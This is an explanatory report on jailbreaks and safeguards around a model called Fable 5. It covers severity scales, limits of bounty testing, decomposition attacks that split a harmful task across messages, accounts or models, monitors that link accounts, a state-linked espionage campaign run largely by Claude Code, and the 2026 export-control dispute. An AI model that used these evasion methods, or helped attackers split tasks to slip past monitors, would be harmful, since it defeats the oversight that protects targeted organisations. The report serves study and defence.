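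By the end of June, Anthropic was using a broader set of terms for jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak reached only requests in the safety margin or somewhat beyond, a narrow one unlocked one specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one unlocked a whole class of them. Anthropic described all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then as minor, including one from Amazon that had contributed to the model's suspension.

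Anthropic then published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack and how easily they can obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated CJS-0, however clever it is. Revealing the system prompt does not count, and Anthropic publishes those prompts itself.

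The same jailbreak can score differently over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Just before then, the jailbreak would have been severe because no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure danger, but someone has to judge what other tools can do, and for now the developer usually makes that judgement about its own product.

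### What a time-limited test cannot show

A test that finds no universal jailbreak sets only a rough limit on how easy one is to find. If testers find them at a constant average rate, and a test of T hours turns up none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/T per hour, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The table applies this to the main tests, with a slightly different calculation for the one that found a universal jailbreak.

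| Test | Hours of effort | Universal jailbreaks found | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype bounty | 3,000 | 0 | One per 1,000 hours |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | One per 780 hours |
| Successor system | 1,736 | 0 | One per 580 hours |
| Public bounty on Fable 5's safeguards | 1,000 | 0 | One per 330 hours |

Ten people working full time would put in 330 hours in less than a week. The true rate of universal jailbreaks may be far lower, but the public bounty was too short to show it. If Fable 5's safeguards had been no harder to break than those in the February 2025 demonstration, where testers found one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, testers in a 1,000-hour bounty would still have found none about three times in four. This comparison is rough because the tasks and participants were different.

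Hours of effort also vary in quality. A contest attracts people willing to sign up, and Anthropic acknowledges that its identity checks limited the number of attempts in the private bounty. A criminal group or an intelligence service would not take part, and someone who found a very valuable jailbreak might prefer to keep or sell it. Etay Maor, of the security company Cato Networks, told SC Media that the safeguards were "speed bumps rather than barricades" and unlikely to stop attackers with enough time, resources and motivation. Anthropic similarly says it expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, after which it would rely on finding the jailbreak and quickly updating the classifiers.

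That plan depends on noticing misuse when it happens. Anthropic told SecurityWeek in June that a wider review of recent usage had found no sign of anyone bypassing the safeguards to generate truly dangerous content. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method in which Claude judges the safety of each conversation immediately after replying. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had labeled potentially harmful, and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others. Since June, it has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. That misuse may not have involved jailbreaks, but its discovery means that an earlier review could have missed serious misuse.

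## Can a classifier recognise a harmful task split into harmless parts?

A classifier that checks one message at a time cannot recognise a split task if every part is harmless. A monitor that also checks earlier messages sometimes can, if it can link them to the same person. Attackers can hide that link, and honest people often ask for the same parts. Developers therefore also store conversations and look for patterns across them, which takes away some of their customers' privacy.

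### How splitting differs from rewording

A good enough classifier could in principle recognise a reworded request, because it is still a request for the restricted thing. If someone instead splits the task into harmless parts, which is called decomposition, no single message contains anything harmful for the classifier to recognise.

Suppose a newspaper hides a prize in a small town, and a chat model must not help anyone find it. A classifier can block "Where is the prize?" in any wording. But a player can ask separately which towns in the county have a clock tower, which lie on a river and which lost their railway station in the 1960s. Only one town is on all three lists, so the answers together identify it. Each is an ordinary question that a tourist might ask, so blocking it would be a false positive.

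*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) formalises the problem of forbidden information leaking through answers that are each safe. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) extends the argument to several models. Someone can give the difficult but innocent parts of a task to a capable, well-guarded model and do the rest with a weaker model that refuses nothing. The guarded model never writes anything harmful, so testing it alone would not reveal the problem.

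The parts of a harmful task can be mundane. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) mentions people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and asked a language model for cover letters and interview answers, which honest applicants also request.

The same researchers measured how much splitting can help an attacker. They assembled 50 multiple-choice biology questions that guarded models usually refuse and that a small, unguarded model answers little better than by guessing. GPT-5 got 1.3 percent right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all the rest. When the small model split up the questions and combined GPT-5's answers, the pair got 50.6 percent right. Answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than carrying out a laboratory project, but the small model clearly gained knowledge that GPT-5 would not have given it directly.

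*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes 253 harmful office tasks for AI agents, such as tampering with audit records, each split into about six parts on average. Three safety classifiers that saw each part alone judged about 97 percent of the parts harmless. If each part had an independent 3 percent chance of being flagged, a six-part task would trigger at least one flag about 17 percent of the time. The researchers designed the tasks to have harmless-looking parts, so the result shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are.

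### How evidence adds up

A series of messages can reveal more than any one of them. Suppose 1 user in 100,000 is pursuing a harmful task, and each message is three times as likely to come from that user as from anyone else. If the messages are independent, the odds that the sender is the harmful user after n messages are

3ⁿ / 99,999.

| Messages | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the sender is pursuing the task |
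|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 243 | 0.24% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 37% |
| 15 | 14,348,907 | 99.3% |

None of these messages is suspicious enough to justify a block, but ten of them would justify a closer look at the account.

Whether a monitor recognises a split task depends on how it combines evidence from different messages. If it scores each message and averages the scores, ten mildly suspicious messages rate no higher than one. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), which reviews defences against attacks spread over a conversation, cites an analysis that finds such averaging inherently inadequate.

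### Why it often fails to add up

Messages from one person are rarely independent. Someone who asks about one clock tower is likely to ask about another, whatever the reason. If a harmful user is three times as likely as a harmless one to send the first message, but only 1.2 times as likely to send each later one given the messages before it, ten messages raise the chance that the user is harmful to just 0.015 percent.

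Honest specialists are a harder problem. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 is a local historian who asks the same series of questions as the treasure hunter. There are 100 such historians for every hunter, so the chance that the sender is the hunter can't exceed 1 in 101, however many messages the monitor reads. Like the historian, a virologist or a penetration tester has honest reasons to ask the same questions as someone planning harm.

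The calculation also assumes that all ten messages come from one account. If the user splits them equally between two accounts, each account reaches only 0.24 percent, and with ten accounts each stays at 0.003 percent. A message sent to another company's model adds nothing, because the monitor doesn't receive it.

### Monitors with a memory

Some safeguards already look beyond a single message. Exchange classifiers do this, and 10a Labs found that the cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5 do too. The whole conversation matters because people can spread a request over several turns. *Cognitive Firewall* cites human testers who used this method to defeat defences more than 70 percent of the time, while single prompts defeated the same defences less than 10 percent of the time.

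In 2025, Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a small monitor that follows a user's requests through a session. It can't follow them into another session, as Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TwinGate*.

Brown and Sabbaghi's team extended a monitor's memory so that it kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts from all sessions. A language model then read these prompts together. The team measured the results with AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5.

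| Detector | What it judges | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, as released | One part of a split task | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on similar attacks | One part of a split task | 0.76 |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on similar attacks | A user's most suspicious prompts | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | A user's most suspicious prompts | 0.86 |

Memory helped the larger model most, raising its AUC from 0.71 to 0.86, perhaps because seeing how the parts fit together takes some knowledge of the subject.

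Even 0.86 is too low for a service with few harmful users. If the scores of harmful and harmless users formed two bell curves of equal width, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless users would catch only about 6 percent of the harmful ones. False positives rose considerably when harmful users also sent many innocent requests.

### Linking accounts

A monitor that looks across accounts has to pick out related messages from everyone else's. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built one in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* and tested it on difficult computer-security exercises, which they treated as forbidden for the experiment. In the simulated attack, a weaker model divided each exercise among stronger ones without disclosing its purpose. The weaker model solved 37 to 40 percent of the exercises this way, but none alone. At a modest false-positive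 rate, an ordinary monitor caught nearly all attacks split within one conversation but only about a fifth of those spread across accounts.

The new monitor first scores each request as usual. It then converts the text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for related texts, and groups the request with related ones from other accounts. Once a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious of them together and decides whether to refuse the latest one. About 99 percent of traffic has almost no extra delay.

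| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linked accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linked accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Linking accounts clearly helped, but these error rates are far too high for a commercial service. A monitor that refused 1.47 percent of harmless conversations would have about 30 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's CBRN system of January 2026. The count of attacks caught is also generous, since an attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any one harmful request.

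Detection is harder still in real traffic, because harmful conversations are much rarer than 1 in 100, and the researchers found that the advantage of linking accounts narrowed as harmless traffic grew. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, a 2026 study of groups of accounts that copy a model's abilities by dividing the questions among themselves, shows how far tests can differ from real traffic. Colluding accounts made up 14 to 50 percent of all accounts in its tests, whereas 50 colluders among 100,000 accounts would be 0.05 percent.

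Brown and Bhargav's team also had six people attack the monitor for two months, using 1,159 user identities. Unexpectedly, the monitor also became better at catching ordinary jailbreaks as attempts accumulated. People trying to evade a classifier tend to reuse variations of the same idea, even when they switch accounts, so their failed attempts help the monitor catch later ones.

TwinGate, the system built by Sun and Li's team, uses no account information. One component learns to group the parts of a harmful task even when their subjects seem unrelated, while another keeps the system from linking harmless requests just because they share a subject. On tasks it had not seen, TwinGate detected more than 76 percent of harmful aims and wrongly flagged less than 0.2 percent of harmless requests. However, the same three language models split the tasks for both training and testing, so TwinGate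 may partly have learned to recognise how those models split tasks.

### A limit that better classifiers cannot remove

Four months later, TwinGate's lead author, Bowen Sun, and a different team proved that no monitor can reliably stop a split task if it cannot tell whose answers will be combined (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*). This conclusion is much more pessimistic than TwinGate's.

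The newspaper's prize illustrates the proof. Three accounts that each ask one of the three questions about towns may belong to one treasure hunter or to three unrelated tourists. The messages, their timing and the accounts are identical in both cases, so any monitor must treat both cases the same way. The cases differ in what happens to the answers after they leave the service.

The monitor can still stop the hunter by blocking one of the necessary questions for everybody, and it does the least damage by choosing the question that tourists ask least. Suppose D tourists ask it, and the monitor wrongly blocks B of them on average. If the hunter gets only one try, the lowest success rate that any monitor can achieve is

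1 − B/D.

If 200 tourists ask about railway stations and the newspaper will tolerate ten wrong blocks, the hunter succeeds 95 percent of the time.

The researchers applied this to 91 programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. When a monitor has several tasks to block, D is the sum of the figures for each task, which here was 1,998. If the monitor may wrongly block at most 1 percent of the harmless requests, or about 114, then even an ideal monitor that blocked every task equally often would let each one through 94 percent of the time.

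Practical monitors did no better. The researchers tested ten policies, including an adapted version of TwinGate, and allowed them to block at most 1 percent of these similar requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated ones. Every policy either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task the defences had not encountered, attackers succeeded at least 99 percent of the time on the first attempt and always by the second.

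The formula also suggests that a defence can work when a harmful task includes a step that honest people almost never ask about. D is then small, and a developer can block that step for everyone with little effect on honest users. The researchers kept only tasks in which every part had at least ten harmless counterparts, so their results do not cover this case. Such steps may be the best argument for broad rules such as Fable 5's restriction on virology, which can block a necessary step even when the classifier cannot detect its purpose.

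The proof also assumes that the service cannot connect attackers' accounts. If honest specialists use established accounts and attackers use new ones, a monitor can treat new accounts more strictly without blocking many specialists. Identity checks could make this easier.

### The hacking campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a real campaign in which the attackers had split their work into parts. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the attackers posed as a security firm doing defensive testing, and Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation by itself.

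Brown and Bhargav's team recount that the attackers in a cyber espionage campaign used their own software to break the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive work, and that Anthropic identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes this work to its Threat Intelligence team, which investigates real cases of misuse. The model's trained refusals had not prevented the campaign.

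The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) dates the campaign to mid-September and reports that some intrusions succeeded. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts, told the affected organisations and added new classifiers. The case is a poor test of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers because Anthropic's real-time blocking in 2025 mainly targeted CBRN weapons.

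Investigators can also use evidence other than the content of a request. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes several accounts that Anthropic closed in 2026. Their users had asked for help with sensitive biology, as many honest scientists do, but they had also evaded Anthropic's geographic restrictions and obscured the purpose of their work. Anthropic could not determine whether they meant any harm. Concealment is useful evidence because honest specialists conceal their activity much less often than they ask about viruses, though a scientist in a country where Claude is unavailable may hide their location just to use it.

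### Thirty days of stored conversations

Anthropic can connect separate sessions only if it still has them. Many business customers had zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic deleted their prompts and answers after processing them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it began to require that prompts and answers be stored for 30 days for that model and for Mythos 5. The rule made little difference to consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

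Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes two kinds of misuse that can be detected only by looking across multiple requests: sending hundreds of variations of a prompt until one works, and large campaigns of espionage or extortion. Anthropic says its staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system has flagged it, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires the company to keep it.

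Customers still had reason to object. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article in *The Batch*, notes that Anthropic can keep flagged material for up to two years and decides for itself what to flag. Hackers can steal stored data, and courts can demand it. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, but customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had never stored theirs. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 under the new rule, as did the ARC Prize Foundation, which would have had to expose the secret questions in its AI tests.

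In its June *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic acknowledged that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". It has been less specific about the benefits. When it revised the policy in September, it cited substantial evidence of attempted misuse, some of it through stolen customer credentials, but did not say how many cases the stored data had helped it find.

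### The changes for business customers

OpenAI put pressure on Anthropic's rule in August by previewing a system called Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The system automatically looks for patterns across a customer's conversations, which stay on the customer's computers or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of any suspicious activity but cannot read the conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the offer with Anthropic's 30-day rule.

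On 1 September, Anthropic announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Business customers can store the 30 days of data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's software scans it and sends any warnings to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to review them. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention, which meant Anthropic gave up the stored conversations it had considered necessary in June. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that real-time classifiers still apply under this temporary arrangement and that the company can withdraw it.

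Sending warnings to the customer works well when an employee misuses Claude or someone uses a stolen password, because the customer wants to stop the misuse too. It works badly if the customer is the attacker. OpenAI's design works better in that case because OpenAI also receives a signal and can act on it. But its staff cannot read the conversation to check whether the alarm was false unless the customer shares it.

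*The Batch* objects that a company's software can still read conversations hidden from its employees, because the software has to decrypt the text to scan it. At the time, neither company had published an independent audit or the criteria its software used to identify misuse.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Anthropic's system entered public beta in November. Storing each customer's data separately protects privacy, but it may make it harder to recognise a harmful task split across different customers. Anthropic did not say in its September announcement whether its software could link the parts of such a task.

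## What happened when a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was reported?

A US government order forced Anthropic to take the model offline. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more ordinary programming requests. This is the clearest documented case of a developer fixing a weakness in its safeguards and creating new false positives as a result.

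### From release to suspension

Anthropic and the government were already on bad terms. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Fortune's reconstruction of the episode, describes a dispute over military uses of Claude that ended with the administration labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It also cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had been giving an earlier Mythos model to a growing list of outside organisations, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic told Fortune that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

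On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. Within days, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to do security work on code they supplied and documented this as a way past its safeguards. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, promptly told the company.

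The government learned of the finding on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from Anthropic's competitors.

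White House officials then asked the NSA to help review the finding. According to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026), a WIRED report, the agency replied that the model's guardrails could be removed. On Friday 12 June, officials told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Herrera and Nolan report that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline.

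The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon, Eastern time, in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own foreign employees, and faced civil and criminal penalties for not complying. In *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, Willison recorded the end of public access with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script got a normal reply just before 9:58 p.m. and an error at 9:59.

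### The government's case

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, gave the administration's side on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the post. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found a way through the guardrails that separate the consumer model from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei declined, and the government reluctantly imposed the controls. He added that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and that a bypass letting people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious.

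Sacks had a point. Anthropic justified Fable 5's unusually broad classifiers by saying that the underlying model was too dangerous for general release. If that is true, a jailbreak is worrying even before anyone knows how much it lets through. But this is a weaker argument for acting within hours, because the danger depends on what the jailbreak lets through.

The two sides also dispute whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who told Politico that the controls came "after begging them for hours to work with us". Another official told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the company had not taken the request seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that its executives had been in touch with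 the White House within 15 minutes. Anthropic could hardly have retrained and tested a classifier in an hour and a half. It could perhaps have withdrawn the model or lowered a classifier's threshold, which would have blocked many more harmless requests.

Officials also gave reasons that had little to do with the jailbreak and that better classifiers for Fable 5 would not have addressed. One told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a concern that a group linked to China had obtained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

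### Anthropic's case

In a statement on the night of the suspension, Anthropic called the finding a narrow potential jailbreak and said the government had so far given it only verbal evidence. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor flaws that were already known. By 30 June, after two weeks of work with Amazon and the government, Anthropic had a fuller account, in which Fable 5 had identified a number of vulnerabilities and written code showing how someone could exploit one of them.

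Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos special.

This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were harmless, since anyone could have got them elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report, says the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. If the flaws were easy to find, strong and weak models would do equally well, so the test would reveal little about whether the technique could get Fable 5 to find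 a flaw that only it could find.

Anthropic may therefore have been right about what the researchers had obtained, and the NSA may have been right about what an attacker might obtain next. Someone could test this by using the technique on difficult, unfamiliar code and comparing Fable 5's results with those of Mythos 5 and weaker models. Neither side has published such a test.

Anthropic also objected to the standard, writing that a government recall of every model with a narrow jailbreak "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on guardrails nobody could bypass. Many security experts think such guardrails are impossible. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), an article in a security newsletter, cites a proof published that same month by Apostol Vassilev of the National Institute of Standards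 and Technology, which is part of the Commerce Department. Vassilev proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof does not establish how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that works, which matters more in practice.

### Was it a jailbreak?

Moussouris thinks it was not. She runs Luta Security, the firm that later criticised the repaired classifier, and she created Microsoft's first programme for paying people who report security flaws. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her.

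Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* argues that the researchers' successful requests were defensive. People who protect software have to find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and the paper describes help with this as the most valuable thing a model can do for them. Fable 5 had refused the researchers' first request, and they needed several manual steps to get test scripts out of its later answers. The paper predicts that Anthropic cannot meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders.

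Dozens of other security professionals signed an open letter on 15 June asking the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they wrote that models of this class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good" compared with others they use every day. The government had placed no such controls on OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers similar help with finding and patching flaws. Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read the Amazon report, so their letter is useful evidence of how Fable 5 compares with other models but adds little about what the researchers did.

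Moussouris and Anthropic largely agree on the facts, but only Moussouris denies that the reported jailbreak was a bypass, because they disagree about what the safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic says its safeguards were meant to block this behaviour as part of a safety margin that covers probably harmless requests, and that getting past them did little damage. Moussouris thinks no safeguard should block it. Government officials thought the safeguards were there to contain a weapon and had failed.

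The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* on 26 June 2026. The paper describes the jailbreak's severity as contested and criticises the government for having no regular way to assess it. CNAS proposes that the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, should collect jailbreak reports, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on models from across the industry and rate the risk. The response could then range from a patch to identity checks or, in the worst cases, withdrawal of the model.

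Such a process would have helped in June. Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same, and CAISI or the NSA could have checked this independently before the Commerce Department acted. Somebody in government may have checked, but no result is public. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that export restrictions on AI models may sometimes be justified, told CyberScoop that such decisions need a transparent, risk-based process with clear rules.

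### What the government has not published

The Commerce Department sent its order as a confidential letter. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the public could read it only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Lutnick gave no reason for the restriction. He cited a rule against exports that serve the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia and China, but did not explain how Fable 5 would serve them or why the order covered citizens of every other country too.

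The government has not released the NSA's review or the report that prompted it. When Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June, he wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Axios reported that it was unclear exactly how the company had addressed the original concerns (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the repair, but the public knows of its favourable verdict only from Anthropic.

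Outsiders therefore know about the finding mainly from Anthropic, which wanted its model back on sale, and from Moussouris, whom Anthropic chose to consult. Their accounts may well be accurate. Repeating the comparison with weaker models would be easy, but it requires the report.

The legal basis is doubtful too. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the rule on foreign nationals inside the United States applies when a company releases technology, such as a program's source code, to them. Someone who uses a chat model sees its answers but not its code or its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The government might reply that distillation lets people copy some of a model's abilities, but the essay argues that export rules do not treat merely potential access to a technology as a release. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the order was "on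 very shaky legal ground". One company sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

### The return and the repair

Talks in Washington had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, but kept the controls on Fable 5. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, presumably because the government could decide who used it, whereas anyone with an account could use Fable 5.

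Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News (2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for others.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier on the behaviour described in the Amazon report. It blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Fable 5 may still answer in a small fraction of cases, though Anthropic says the information would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The company also acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

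Anthropic had to block attempts to uncover vulnerabilities in code, and this can also block harmless requests, because an ordinary request to fix code can look just like such an attempt.

Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase, but even a small one would affect many people. If programmers had 10 million exchanges with Fable 5 and the new classifier wrongly blocked an additional 0.1 percent of them, there would be 10,000 more interruptions. If people tried the reported technique 1,000 times in the same period, the classifier would stop at least 990 attempts, including some by defenders.

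The 99 percent figure does not show how well the classifier would work against a variation on the technique or an attacker who keeps trying.

It is unclear how much the repair improved safety. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. A user blocked when asking about the code in the Amazon report might therefore get an equally useful answer from Opus 4.8, unless that model's own safeguards stopped it. The new classifier adds protection only where Fable 5 can do something that Opus 4.8 cannot. The repair helped get the model back, but it made users only slightly safer if Anthropic was right that the technique gave no access to such abilities, whereas it may have closed a serious gap if the NSA was right.

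In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that the burden on defenders was exactly what she had warned of. She was wrong that Anthropic could not block the behaviour, at least for the technique in the report, but right about who would be harmed. She pointed out that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5 and must use the weaker substitute. She also believes that other American developers are now under pressure to make their filters oversensitive to avoid being singled out by the government, though she names no developer that has done so.

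In September, Anthropic began letting all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, so anyone may now ask for much of what the Amazon researchers obtained in June.

### The four categories of cyber use

Shortly after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic explained how it sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. The categories reflect how much an answer would help attackers compared with defenders.

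Anthropic admits that the prohibited category includes some things defenders regularly do, such as practising ways to avoid detection. It blocks them anyway because they can cause great harm and often appear in real attacks.

High-risk dual use includes the everyday work of penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems. Anthropic expects to block this work until it has better ways of giving access only to people it can trust.

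The scheme does not cover some misconduct with computers, including online fraud, cheating in games and stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. Separate classifiers cover some of it, and Anthropic does not consider all of the rest harmful.

The Amazon finding has features of both low-risk and high-risk use. Finding flaws that other models can also find is low-risk dual use, which fits Anthropic's description of the episode as borderline. But one answer contained code that showed how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk. Moussouris describes the researchers' scripts as tests of whether a patch works. The same script can be both a patch test and an exploit, because a program that triggers a flaw to check a patch will also trigger it on an unpatched computer.

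### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

During the dispute, officials and Anthropic had no common way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic outlined one on 30 June and soon published a fuller draft, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has four axes, three of which resemble ones CNAS had proposed a few days earlier.

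| Axis | Low score | High score | Closest CNAS axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The answers significantly speed up even experts | Unlocks |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works for many targets and kinds of attack | Universality |
| Ease of weaponisation | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try | None |
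| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public | Diffusion |

CNAS also proposed an axis called depth, which the CJS lacks. Depth describes whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. This could matter for Fable 5, because the UK AI Security Institute had quickly obtained single answers from the launch version but could not reliably get it to finish a long malicious task.

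Capability gain and ease of weaponisation measure different kinds of skill. A jailbreak may produce answers that would help an expert hacker but work only for someone very good at prompting language models, in which case it would score high for gain and low for ease. If a technique mixes many wrong answers with right ones, its gain is lower, because the attacker still has to know enough to tell them apart.

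The person rating a jailbreak adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

However, a jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other factors. Without this rule, a famous trick that anyone could use on any subject would score points for breadth, ease and discoverability even if it gave attackers nothing new. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and a harmless example of a common database attack, of the kind found in many tutorials, as CJS-0.

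When both scores are above zero, a high score on one axis can make up for a low score on another. So a modest gain that anyone can copy from a website might get the same total as a larger gain that only a specialist could reproduce.

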